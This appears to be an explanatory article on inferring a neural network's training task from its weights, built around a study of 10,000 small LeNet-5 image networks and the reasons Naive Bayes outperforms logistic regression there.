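# Inferring a neural network's training task from its weights, and what above-chance accuracy shows

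## Background: networks as examples, and the classifiers that sort them

Weight space learning is a branch of machine learning whose data are trained neural networks. A researcher collects networks the way others collect photographs, takes the numbers inside each one as its description, and looks for patterns across the collection. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, divide the field into work on the geometry of those numbers, work on compact summaries of them, and work on generating new ones. One of its simplest problems is to name a network's training task from the numbers alone. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, posed that problem for 10,000 small image networks and ten possible tasks, and their best classifier was right 72% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. (A hypernetwork is a network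 that produces the numbers for another network, which is what they built the collection for.)

### What weights are, and why no two training runs agree

A neural network passes an input through layers of units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a factor, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Each layer feeds the next, and the layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the factors and biases, which together are called the weights. In an image network, many of the units are filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture.

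Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

> new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

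Training then moves to the next batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and Kurtenbach and Shamir trained each of their networks for 25 epochs.

Nothing in this procedure makes two runs arrive at the same weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness: the starting weights, the shuffling of the data, random alterations to the training images, random operations inside the network, and tiny inconsistencies in the low-level software that does the arithmetic. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) illustrates the last of these with runs that had the same starting weights and the same order of batches but still produced different models.

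Summers and Dinneen then removed every source of randomness and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs, one of two networks that initially differed only in that weight classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both reached about 90% by the end of training, so neither run was meaningfully worse. But across many such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost the same as pairs with entirely different random starts (10.7%). Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed that changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, and found that the effect fades quickly when the change comes later.

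Two networks trained on the same pictures of churches will perform about equally well but have different weights. Anything the weights of a hundred such networks have in common must be a statistical tendency, because the exact values differ from network to network.

### One network, one row

Most off-the-shelf classifiers expect a table with one example per row and one measurement per column. A network's weights sit in several arrays of different sizes, and flattening lays these arrays end to end so that the network fits in one row. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) go layer by layer, writing out each filter's weights and then the layer's biases, to turn the whole network into one long vector.

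Kurtenbach and Shamir's networks follow LeNet-5, a small design from the 1990s with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Each network's ten arrays flatten to 91,481 numbers. The public card for the collection, *Neural Networks Dataset for Hypernetworks Research*, shows part of one row, named "church_649", which begins 0.0572, 0.0594, −0.0007 and ends 0.2816, 0.3210, −0.1104. The first numbers are biases from the first layer, so the order differs from that of Eilertsen and colleagues. The difference doesn't matter as long as every network in the table uses the same order, so that each column always holds the number from the same position.

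The table has 10,000 rows, one per network, with 91,481 columns for the weights and one for the training task, which is the label. A meta-classifier is a classifier that learns to predict this label from the weights, and the networks it examines are its target networks.

A meta-classifier's examples are networks, just as an image classifier's are images, so the experimenter has to divide the networks into training and test sets. Kurtenbach and Shamir put 70% of theirs into the training set and kept the rest for testing. Without that division a high score would mean little, because a classifier with 91,481 input columns could simply memorise the networks it was trained on. Eilertsen and colleagues also had to deal with near-duplicates, because they saved 20 snapshots of each network during training, 320,000 snapshots from 16,000 networks. Splitting the snapshots at random would have put near-duplicates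 of the same network in both the training and test sets. They divided whole networks instead, with 10,000 for training and 3,000 for testing in the larger of their two collections.

### What the label stands for

The label column answers the question "what was this network trained to do?", and that phrase has at least four meanings.

A network's training task can mean its training data or its task label, which is the question it is trained to answer. *MLDS* (2021), a collection of thousands of networks, labels each network with the name of its training data. Eilertsen and colleagues used five image collections, including MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, and SVHN, which holds house numbers photographed from the street. Networks trained on either collection learn to identify the digit in a picture, so a meta-classifier that separates MNIST networks from SVHN networks is distinguishing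 two sources of data for nearly the same question. In Kurtenbach and Shamir's work, all the "church" networks were trained to decide whether a picture shows a church, but each was trained on its own random draw of pictures without churches.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises. All the networks in Eilertsen and colleagues' study had the same objective, cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Their meta-classifiers could still recognise the dataset, which shows that differences in data can have detectable effects on the weights even when the objective is constant. Because the objective never varied, this result is not evidence that meta-classifiers can identify objectives.

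Finally, the label can be a badly misleading guide to how the trained network behaves. The chain-saw detectors of Kurtenbach and Shamir have an average accuracy of 90.3%, but their average recall is 0.068, which means that on average they detect about 7% of actual chain saws. Only 9–10% of each network's training images show its target, so a network that always answered "no" would also score about 90% on a similar mix of test images.

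"Training task" is best used only for the task defined by a network's training data and labels, whether or not the network learned it. A meta-classifier's correct prediction of the training task therefore does not, alone, show how the network behaves.

### The same network in a different order

Each column of the table holds the number from the same position in every network, but the position of a hidden unit within its layer is arbitrary.

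Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, both using ReLU. The first unit computes ReLU(2x + 1) and the second ReLU(−x + 3). The output is 4 times the first, minus 5 times the second, plus 0.5. Now swap the two units, each taking its connections along:

| | Input weight, unit 1 | Input weight, unit 2 | Bias, unit 1 | Bias, unit 2 | Output weight, unit 1 | Output weight, unit 2 | Output bias |
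|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Units swapped | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 4 | 0.5 |

For x = 1, the original units give 3 and 2, and the output is 4 × 3 − 5 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. In the swapped network the units give 2 and 3, and the output is −5 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 0.5, again 2.5. The outputs match for every x, because the two sums have the same terms in a different order. The outgoing weights must be swapped too. Swapping only the input weights and biases would give 4 × 2 − 5 × 3 + 0.5 = −6.5 for x = 1, so the network would compute a different function.

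This operation is called a hidden-unit permutation. It reorders the units of a hidden layer together with their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Two weights are interchangeable if such a permutation can move one into the other's place. In the example, the two input weights are interchangeable, as are the two hidden biases and the two output weights. The output bias always stays in place.

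Filters can be swapped in the same way, as Han and colleagues note. A LeNet-5 from the Kurtenbach and Shamir collection has hidden layers of 6, 16, 120 and 84 units, and multiplying the number of possible orders for each layer gives about 3 × 10^341 arrangements of the same network. The distance between two rows is therefore a poor guide to how similar the networks are. The two rows in the table above are 13.7 apart, nearly twice the length of either vector, yet they represent the same function. Eilertsen and colleagues give this as a reason to train a meta-classifier, since two networks with the same training setup may well be further apart than two with different setups, so measuring distances directly will not sort them.

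### How each classifier decides

Naive Bayes begins with a description of each class. From the training rows with the label "church" it computes the mean and the variance of every column, and it does the same for the other nine labels. The Gaussian version treats each weight, within a class, as a draw from a bell curve N with that mean and variance. Given a new network with weights w_1, w_2 and so on, it chooses the class c that makes this sum largest:

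> log prior(c) + Σ_k log N(w_k; mean_ck, variance_ck)

The prior is the class's share of the training set. With equal classes it is the same for all ten and drops out, which leaves the bell curves, where

> log N(w; m, v) = −½ log(2πv) − (w − m)² / (2v)

Suppose some weight has mean 0.04 among church networks and −0.06 among golf-ball networks, with variance 0.01 in both (the figures are invented). A new network has 0.05 in that column. The log-likelihood is then higher under "church" by (0.11² − 0.01²) / 0.02 = 0.6, which makes the value about 1.8 times as likely under "church". One column is weak evidence, but the rule adds up these differences over 91,481 columns, and many small differences can add up to a large one.

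Adding the logarithms is valid only if the weights are independent within a class, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. The method is called "naive" because it assumes this. According to the *Naive Bayes* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the method often picks the right class even where the assumption looks far too simple, but the probabilities it gives are not very reliable. Ten classes and 91,481 columns require some 1.8 million means and variances, but the assumption lets each be estimated separately from a single column, and roughly 700 training networks are plenty for estimating a mean. Kurtenbach and Shamir do not specify which version of Naive Bayes they ran, but the Gaussian version is the natural choice for columns of positive and negative decimals.

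A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether weight 40,112 is at most 0.03. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the algorithm picks the column and threshold at each step that leave the two resulting groups least mixed. One common measure of mixing, the Gini impurity, is 0.9 for ten equally common classes and 0 for a group with a single class. The prediction is the most common class in the group where the new network ends up.

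A single decision tree overfits easily, so a random forest averages many of them. Each tree is trained on its own random resample of the rows and often considers only a random subset of the columns at each split. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and scikit-learn's *Ensembles* notes that averaging can cancel some of them out.

Gradient boosting instead builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. The final score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Kurtenbach and Shamir used the implementation introduced in *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), which penalizes complicated trees to discourage overfitting.

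Logistic regression has no thresholds and no bell curves. For each class it holds one coefficient per column, multiplies every weight of the target network by its coefficient, adds everything up with a constant, and picks the class with the highest total. Training adjusts all the coefficients jointly. A column can therefore count for a class or against it, in proportion to its value, and in no other way. (Kurtenbach and Shamir also tried a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes.)

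A multilayer perceptron is a neural network, used here to classify other neural networks. It differs from logistic regression in having hidden layers, which allow it to respond to combinations of columns, according to scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)*. The one that Kurtenbach and Shamir trained has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its first layer alone has over 23 million weights, set from about 7,000 training networks. It is also susceptible to the same instability as the networks it classifies. When Summers and Dinneen slightly changed one starting weight of a linear classifier, a close relative of logistic regression, the trained model made exactly the same predictions as before, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make the predictions diverge.

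## The experiment on ten thousand image networks

Kurtenbach and Shamir sorted their networks by task mainly to check that the collection was suitable for research on hypernetworks. The idea became popular with *HyperNetworks* (2016), in which Ha, Dai and Le used a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. This gave respectable results in image classification with fewer weights to learn. Kurtenbach and Shamir want a more ambitious model that would learn from thousands of trained networks and then produce a new one for a given task without training it, which could save a lot of time and energy.

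The researchers suggest that one way to generate weights is with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fakes and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. They reason that if a classifier can tell church networks from golf-ball networks, the weights must contain patterns that a discriminator could detect and a generator could reproduce. The claim about the discriminator is easier to accept, because a classifier can succeed using a modest number of differences, while a generator has to produce 91,481 numbers that work together. The study does not cover auditing.

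### One image collection, ten questions

Eilertsen and colleagues had compared networks trained on different image collections. Kurtenbach and Shamir thought that telling such networks apart would do little to help someone generate a classifier, so they took all ten tasks from a single collection, Imagenette, and used a single architecture. This also makes their result more interesting evidence about what weights reveal, because a meta-classifier can't distinguish the networks by their number of outputs or input image size, which are the same for all 10,000.

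Imagenette is a set of pictures from ten easily distinguished classes of the much larger ImageNet. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that makes machine-learning tools, put it together so that people could try out ideas quickly. The classes are tench (a freshwater fish), English springer (a spaniel), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. For each class, Kurtenbach and Shamir trained 1,000 networks to classify pictures as showing it or not.

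They say that randomly drawing pictures from the other nine classes made every network different. They do not state how many pictures each network was trained on, so it is hard to tell how much the draws differed. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 9,469 training images for this version of Imagenette, or about 950 per class. If a church network used all of its churches, and these made up 9–10% of its training pictures, it would need between 8,500 and 9,600 other pictures, but the training images include only about 8,500. In that case, a thousand church networks trained on almost the same pictures, and so did the golf-ball networks, with only the labels changed. The draws could have varied much more if each network used only some of the available churches.

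All the networks have the same five layers:

| Layer | Output | Weights | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 32 × 32 × 6 | 456 | 0.5% |
| Second convolutional | 12 × 12 × 16 | 2,416 | 2.6% |
| Third convolutional | 2 × 2 × 120 | 48,120 | 52.6% |
| First fully connected | 84 | 40,404 | 44.2% |
| Second fully connected | 1 | 85 | 0.1% |
| Total | | 91,481 | 100% |

The first layer has six filters. Each covers a 5 × 5 patch in three colour channels and has one bias, which makes 6 × (5 × 5 × 3 + 1) = 456 weights. The last layer combines 84 inputs and a bias into the network's single output. Nearly 97% of the weights are in the third and fourth layers, so a meta-classifier that treats all columns alike gets most of its input from those two layers.

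Kurtenbach and Shamir chose LeNet-5 partly because it is small. Even so, training took more than 27 hours on a cluster with 11,039 processor cores, or about 30 core-hours per network if every core was busy throughout. A deeper design would have taken more computation to train and added columns to a table that already has far more columns than rows.

### Six classifiers on the same table

With 7,000 networks for training and 3,000 held out for testing and validation, the six meta-classifiers scored as follows:

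| Meta-classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 69% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 49% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Support vector machine | 25% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 19% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Precision for "church" is the share of networks the classifier labels "church" that are church networks. Recall is the share of church networks that the classifier labels correctly, and F1 is a kind of average of the two that is low if either is low. The figures in the table appear to be averages over the ten tasks.

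If all 3,000 held-out networks were scored, Naive Bayes classified about 2,160 of them correctly, and Kurtenbach and Shamir report a p-value below 0.00001. XGBoost uses a very different method and was nearly as accurate, which makes it less likely that the 72% is due to a quirk of Naive Bayes or a mistake in running it. A flaw in the data or the split would affect both methods.

All six classifiers used the same rows, columns and labels, but their accuracies ranged from 72% down to exactly chance. Someone who had tried only logistic regression might have concluded that the networks' weights contain no information about the task. Kurtenbach and Shamir attribute Naive Bayes's lead to the weights being independent of one another.

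They put the most work into the multilayer perceptron, but it still performed poorly. They tried batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), dropout (which switches off a random 60% of units at each training step), a random search over settings and several changes of architecture, and they attribute the poor result to the number of columns. Its precision is well below its recall, which suggests that it assigned too many networks to a few classes and too few to others. They don't make clear whether they chose its settings on the same networks that they used for the final score. If they did, 19% slightly overstates its performance. Naive Bayes has hardly any settings to choose, so this problem is less likely to affect its 72%.

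### Where the weights of different tasks differ

Kurtenbach and Shamir also compared the tasks without any classifier. For each layer they took the distribution of weights in one class of networks, that is, how often each size of weight occurs, and measured how far it was from the distribution in another class. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

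> JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

where the sums run over all the possible sizes of weight. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they do not overlap at all. To give an idea of the scale, suppose that half of the weights in one layer are positive and two thirds in another. Counting only positive and negative, the divergence is about 0.02. It reaches 0.09 when the second share rises to 83%.

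Here are their results, with the smallest layer first:

| Layer | Weights per network | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fully connected | 85 | 0.0218 | 0.0904 | 0.2394 |
| First convolutional | 456 | 0.0071 | 0.0357 | 0.1001 |
| Second convolutional | 2,416 | 0.0050 | 0.0256 | 0.0723 |
| First fully connected | 40,404 | 0.0024 | 0.0201 | 0.0680 |
| Third convolutional | 48,120 | 0.0019 | 0.0200 | 0.0566 |

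The tasks differ most in the last layer, where the average divergence is 0.09. In all three columns, the fewer weights a layer has, the higher the divergence. Kurtenbach and Shamir expected the last layer to differ most because they thought convolutional layers narrow the range of the weights and make the classes look alike, while fully connected layers widen it again. But the first fully connected layer differs across tasks about as little as the third convolutional layer (0.0201 against 0.0200), and the first convolutional layer shows the second-largest differences.

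Sampling noise could explain part of this pattern, since two small samples from the same source look less alike than two large ones. It probably isn't the main cause, because a thousand networks supply 85,000 last-layer weights per task, enough for a stable distribution. A simple check would be to split the church networks into two halves and measure the divergence between them. The study has no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller values reflect real differences.

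The divergences also do little to explain the 72%. They ignore position, so shuffling the weights within a layer would leave them unchanged, whereas Naive Bayes estimates a separate mean and variance for every column. And the layer with the largest differences accounts for only 85 of the 91,481 columns. Training Naive Bayes on each layer alone and comparing the accuracies would show which layers matter. Kurtenbach and Shamir did something like this with the multilayer perceptron, their second-weakest classifier, but published only loss curves. It is therefore unknown whether the 72% comes from a few revealing weights near the output or from tiny differences across the big middle layers.

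### A second figure, and some missing details

The collection's own page, *Neural Networks Dataset for Hypernetworks Research*, gives different numbers. It lists 10,610 networks, 1,061 per task, and reports 87% accuracy without naming a classifier. Adding 6% more networks is unlikely to raise accuracy by 15 points. A different classifier or some preparation of the weights seems a more plausible reason, but this is a guess.

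The page and the paper have the same table of how well the networks perform, and all 132 figures in it agree to the third decimal. Many of those figures are minimums and maximums, and 610 extra networks should have changed at least a few of them. Both tables therefore probably describe the same set of networks, which would mean that one of the two counts is wrong or rounded. The journal version of the Kurtenbach and Shamir article, published in *Electronics* in July 2025, gives 10,000 networks and an accuracy of 72%. The 72% is the better figure to use because it comes with a named method and a stated split. Both accuracy figures are far above 10%.

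Some details that would help interpret the result are missing from both places. Kurtenbach and Shamir do not state which variant of Naive Bayes they used, whether they rescaled the columns first, or whether they repeated the experiment with other random splits. They also give no confusion matrix, the table that shows how often the classifier chose each answer for each true class. Without it, an accuracy of 72% could mean that the classifier recognises every task about equally well, or that it recognises seven perfectly and almost always gets the other three wrong. The matrix would also show whether the classifier tended to mix up particular tasks, such as garbage trucks and gas pumps, which might reflect something about the pictures themselves.

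The most serious omission is that Kurtenbach and Shamir do not report the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or say whether each network began from fresh random weights. If all 10,000 runs had the same starting weights, the fifth filter of one network would tend to resemble the fifth filter of the next, and each column of the table would mean roughly the same thing for every network. If each run started from fresh weights, there would be no reason to expect the fifth filters to have anything in common, and an accuracy of 72% would be much more surprising.

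Much of this would be easy to settle, because the weights are public, Kurtenbach and Shamir list a public repository for their code, and fitting Naive Bayes to 7,000 rows takes minutes on an ordinary computer. But no later study appears to use the collection, whose page showed 29 downloads in a month. Kurtenbach and Shamir planned to add larger architectures such as ResNet and to build the adversarial generator themselves.

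Northeastern University (2026) describes DeepWeightFlow, a model by Saumya Gupta, Scott Biggs and colleagues that generates complete sets of weights for several architectures. The resulting networks need no further training. So Kurtenbach and Shamir's goal of generating networks was realistic, although this doesn't show whether their classifier could have helped to reach it.

### Four claims that the 72% might support

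Kurtenbach and Shamir write that machine learning can identify what a network "is trained to classify". This could mean at least four things. Each of the following claims is stronger than the last, but they are not strictly nested, because a classifier might well succeed on other networks for reasons unrelated to the content of the task.

1. The weights carry information about the label in this population of networks. The training task is then decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it better than chance for networks it has not seen, as long as they come from the same collection. The study supports this directly, and one successful classifier is enough. The 10% for logistic regression doesn't count against it, because a classifier can easily miss information that is there.

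2. The classifier reads the content of the task, so that when it answers "church" it is responding to something in the weights that has to do with churches. This needs more than a high score. The ten tasks may also differ in how hard they are, for example, and a classifier could learn to recognise the effects of that instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran into a related problem with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, that read the weights of small image networks as text. It correctly named a well-known image collection, CIFAR-10, for networks trained on it, but it gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. A correct guess about the training data, Ahmed points out, is not in itself evidence that the model understood the weights.

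3. The classifier would work on other networks. All 3,000 held-out networks had the same architecture, image collection and training procedure as the 7,000 in the training set, and Kurtenbach and Shamir themselves list the single architecture as a limitation. Their classifiers cannot even accept a network with a different number of weights. Given a LeNet-5 trained to detect bicycles, they would have to pick one of the ten Imagenette classes.

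4. Whoever knows the label knows how the network behaves. The chain-saw detectors, which miss most chain saws, already count against this. There is a simple way to see how far apart the label and the behaviour can be. Suppose someone made up a network by drawing each of its 91,481 weights at random from the bell curves that Naive Bayes has learned for "church". The classifier would almost certainly call it a church network. But nobody would have checked that the weights fit together, and it might not be able to detect a single church.

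## Why Naive Bayes can succeed where logistic regression fails

Kurtenbach and Shamir attribute the success of Naive Bayes to its assumption of independence, which they think holds for neural networks. In their view, knowing some weights does not normally help to predict another, whereas some pixels of an image do help to predict others. They offer no measurement to support this.

Even if they are right about independence, it would explain only half of the result. Suppose that all the weights are independent, and that the tasks differ in the mean of each column but not in its variance. When Naive Bayes compares two classes, the squared terms in its formula then cancel, which leaves

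> log-odds of class 1 over class 2 = Σ_k (mean_1k − mean_2k) w_k / variance_k + constant

This is a weighted sum, like the score that logistic regression computes, and given enough data the two methods would agree. So independence might explain why Naive Bayes does well, but not why logistic regression does so badly on the same table. For logistic regression to do that badly, the tasks must differ in something that a weighted sum misses. The obvious candidate is the variance, because the terms in w² no longer cancel when the variances differ.

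### Weights that predict one another

The premise is doubtful too. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) trained only some of a network's weights and predicted the rest. Filters in image networks tend to be smooth, so they learned the weights at a few random positions in each filter and interpolated the others, relying most on nearby positions. In the best case they predicted more than 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, learning only a quarter of the weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. A filter's weights can therefore be about as smooth as a picture, so the comparison with pixels undercuts Kurtenbach and Shamir's argument.

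Naive Bayes assumes that columns are independent across networks trained on the same task. Denil and colleagues did not quite test this assumption. They made their predictions during training, so the learned weights could adapt to the predicted ones, and *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) points out that their predictors depend on the task.

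Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing this in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They measured how the nine positions of 3 × 3 filters vary together, and found strong correlations between neighbouring positions in a small network trained on MNIST. In a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, these correlations appeared in every layer and were stronger in the later ones. They found no correlation between the channels of a convolutional layer (the outputs of its different filters), but warn that their method could hardly have found any, because channels can appear in any order. Even if two filters are closely related in every network, the correlation between any two fixed columns averages out to almost nothing when the pair's location differs from network to network.

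That helps Naive Bayes, which works column by column, but the dependence is still there. It can be seen in the spectrum of a whole weight matrix, which records how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that this spectrum looks like that of a matrix of independent random numbers before training, but has a heavy tail afterwards, which indicates strong correlations. This holds across different networks and datasets.

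The bell curves are also only an approximation. In the MNIST networks of Fortuin and colleagues, very large weights were more common than they would be under a bell curve. If Kurtenbach and Shamir used the Gaussian version, it probably outperformed logistic regression even though both of its assumptions were violated, so something else must explain its lead.

### Why interchangeable weights have the same distribution

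Hidden-unit permutations suggest a different explanation. The argument below is not a finding of Kurtenbach and Shamir, and it assumes that each network began from its own random weights, which they do not report.

Before training, the program draws any two first-layer filters from the same distribution, so a start with the two filters swapped is exactly as likely as the original. The swapped network computes the same function, so its loss is the same and the gradients for the two filters are swapped. If it trains on the same batches, each step preserves the swap, and training ends with the original result except that the two filters have traded places. The two outcomes are therefore equally likely, so over many runs the first filter's weights must have the same distribution as the second filter's.

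Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) state in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* that permutations leave the distribution of trained weights unchanged if they leave the distribution of starting weights unchanged and training from a permuted start gives the permuted result. They note that the usual random starts meet the first condition, and that ordinary gradient descent and its variant Adam meet the second. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) has a proof for gradient descent that extends to convolutional networks. Piven and colleagues add that a finite collection of networks need not show the symmetry exactly, because it is a property of the underlying distribution.

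In Kurtenbach and Shamir's LeNet-5, the 91,481 weights fall into 135 groups of interchangeable weights:

| Layer | Groups of ordinary weights | Groups of biases | Total groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 75 groups of 6 | 1 group of 6 | 76 |
| Second convolutional | 25 groups of 96 | 1 group of 16 | 26 |
| Third convolutional | 25 groups of 1,920 | 1 group of 120 | 26 |
| First fully connected | 4 groups of 10,080 | 1 group of 84 | 5 |
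| Second fully connected | 1 group of 84 | the output bias alone | 2 |
| Total | 130 | 5 | 135 |

A filter in the first layer has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 positions, each tied to a fixed location and color channel in the image. The six filters can be reordered but the positions cannot, so the weights form 75 groups of six interchangeable weights. In the second layer, both the input channels and the filters can be reordered. Each of the 25 positions has weights from 6 input channels to 16 filters, and all 96 are interchangeable. The third layer works the same way, with 16 × 120 = 1,920 weights at each position. Each of its 120 filters produces a 2 × 2 map, so the first fully connected layer receives signals from four fixed locations, with 120 × 84 = 10,080 interchangeable weights for each. Only the output bias is not interchangeable with any other parameter.

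Within each class, then, all the columns of a group have the same mean and variance, but these values can differ between classes.

### What each classifier can use

Given enough training networks, the estimates that Naive Bayes makes for the columns of a group settle on the same mean m and variance v. The contribution of a group of n weights to the score of a class is then

> −½ n log(2πv) − (Q − 2mS + nm²) / (2v)

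where S is the sum of the group's weights and Q is the sum of their squares. Nothing else about the individual weights matters. For all its 91,481 columns, Naive Bayes ends up comparing 269 numbers: S and Q for 134 groups, plus the output bias.

Logistic regression can use even less information. Suppose that two interchangeable weights are equally often (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in networks trained on task A, and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) in networks trained on task B. Each weight averages zero for both tasks, and the two weights always sum to zero. Their squares add up to 2 for task A and 8 for task B, which identifies the task perfectly, but logistic regression puts a single threshold on a weighted sum of the weights, and no such threshold separates the two tasks.

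The general argument takes three steps. Start with any set of coefficients for a linear classifier, and apply a hidden-unit permutation to the coefficients. Because the permutation leaves the distribution of networks unchanged, the new classifier has the same expected loss as the old one. Now average the coefficients over all the permutations, which makes them equal within each group. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, meaning that the loss at an average of several settings is never higher than the average of their losses. So the averaged classifier is at least as good as the one it came from:

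> loss(average of permuted coefficients) ≤ average of their losses = original loss

A best linear classifier can therefore give interchangeable weights equal coefficients, and all it uses is the 134 group sums and the output bias. (The argument concerns the loss and not the accuracy. In the example above, a straight line that cuts off the point (2, −2) would classify three of the four cases correctly, but logistic regression would not choose it, because the line puts (−2, 2) far on the wrong side.)

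This does not yet predict an accuracy of 10%, since the group sums could differ between tasks. They could not differ if the hidden units use tanh, the starting weights are symmetric around zero, and the network shrinks its maps by taking averages rather than maximums. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's function unchanged, and the same reasoning as for swaps applies. Every weight then has mean zero for every task, again except the output bias, so a best linear classifier would have one useful column out of 91,481. The original LeNet-5 used a function of this kind. Kurtenbach and Shamir don't state which function they used, and the argument fails with ReLU.

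The histograms for church and English springer networks show layers centred close to zero, with means such as −0.003 and 0.0016 and standard deviations of 0.172 and 0.156. This is only weak support, because a layer can average zero even if the groups within it do not.

### How small differences in spread add up

If the means are nearly useless, Naive Bayes has to rely on the variances, and very small differences can be enough. Imagine two tasks whose networks have the same means, but for one task the weights in the first fully connected layer have a standard deviation 2% larger than for the other. Someone who guessed the task from a single weight would be right about 50.5% of the time. In terms of log-likelihood, one weight favours the true task by only about

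> log(1.02) + 1 / (2 × 1.02²) − ½ ≈ 0.0004

on average. The unit is the nat, and an advantage of one nat makes a class about 2.7 times as likely. But the layer has 40,404 weights, and 40,404 × 0.0004 is about 16 nats, or odds of roughly nine million to one. If the weights were independent and the classifier knew both standard deviations exactly, it would be right 99.8% of the time.

Naive Bayes has to estimate each column's mean and variance separately from about 700 networks per task. This leaves an error of about 2.7% in each standard deviation, which is larger than the 2% difference it has to detect. The errors partly cancel over thousands of columns, but they still reduce the accuracy in this example to about 84%. A classifier that pooled the columns of each group would avoid nearly all of that loss.

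Variation between networks of the same task does more damage. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, prove that trained weights in a fully connected network are exchangeable, which is the symmetry described above, and stress that this is weaker than independence. For very large layers, a classical theorem then allows each weight to be written as

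> weight from unit i to unit j = f(A, B_j, C_i, D_ij)

where B and C belong to the two units, D belongs to the single connection, and A is a random factor that all the weights in the layer share. One run may happen to end with slightly larger weights throughout, for example, and another with slightly smaller ones.

Suppose A makes the standard deviation vary by 3% among networks trained on the same task. The two tasks still differ by 2% on average, so the midpoint between them is 1% from each. A network now falls on the correct side about 63% of the time. More weights hardly help, because they all share the same deviation.

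Naive Bayes would ignore this, because it treats the 40,404 weights as separate pieces of evidence. For a network 3% above the midpoint, it would compute an advantage of nearly 50 nats, or odds of about 10^21 to 1, when the correct odds are about 2 to 1. This overconfidence doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since the more likely class can still get the higher score. But it makes the probabilities useless, and it lets weak evidence from a large layer outweigh good evidence from a small one.

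The real differences in spread are probably larger than 2%. If spread alone accounted for the average divergence of 0.02 that Kurtenbach and Shamir measured in the two largest layers, the standard deviations of two tasks would typically differ by about a quarter. (A standard routine in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the divergence. If they reported that value instead, the difference would be about 4%.) With gaps that large, an error rate of 28% suggests that networks trained on the same task also vary a good deal.

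Results on a related problem are consistent with this explanation. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image networks and predicted each one's accuracy from its 4,970 weights. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On networks trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, gradient-boosted trees reached 0.97 from the raw weights, and a nearly linear model reached 0.66. They then replaced the weights with 56 summary statistics: the mean, variance and five percentiles of each layer's biases and of its other weights. These statistics ignore the order of the weights within each layer, but the boosted trees did slightly better with them, reaching 0.98.

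Unterthiner and colleagues also shuffled the weights of their test networks. Shuffling within a convolutional layer changed the predictions by less than 5 percentage points on average, while shuffling across the whole network changed them by more than 11. So the trees had learned, without being designed to, to rely largely on properties that don't depend on order within a layer. The parallel is limited because the researchers deliberately varied the training settings, including the variance of the starting weights, so the spread was bound to be informative. They also predicted accuracy, not the training task.

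### Trees, and too many columns

The symmetry argument explains the tree results less well. If each column favours the right answer by only a few ten-thousandths of a nat, splitting on a single column gives a tree almost no information. Yet XGBoost was right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for random forest.

Part of the gap between boosting and random forests may come from how they combine their trees. A random forest only averages its trees, while boosting adds them up, so boosting can build a score from many small contributions, much as Naive Bayes does. It can also approximate a sum of squares by raising the score when a weight is far from zero in either direction.

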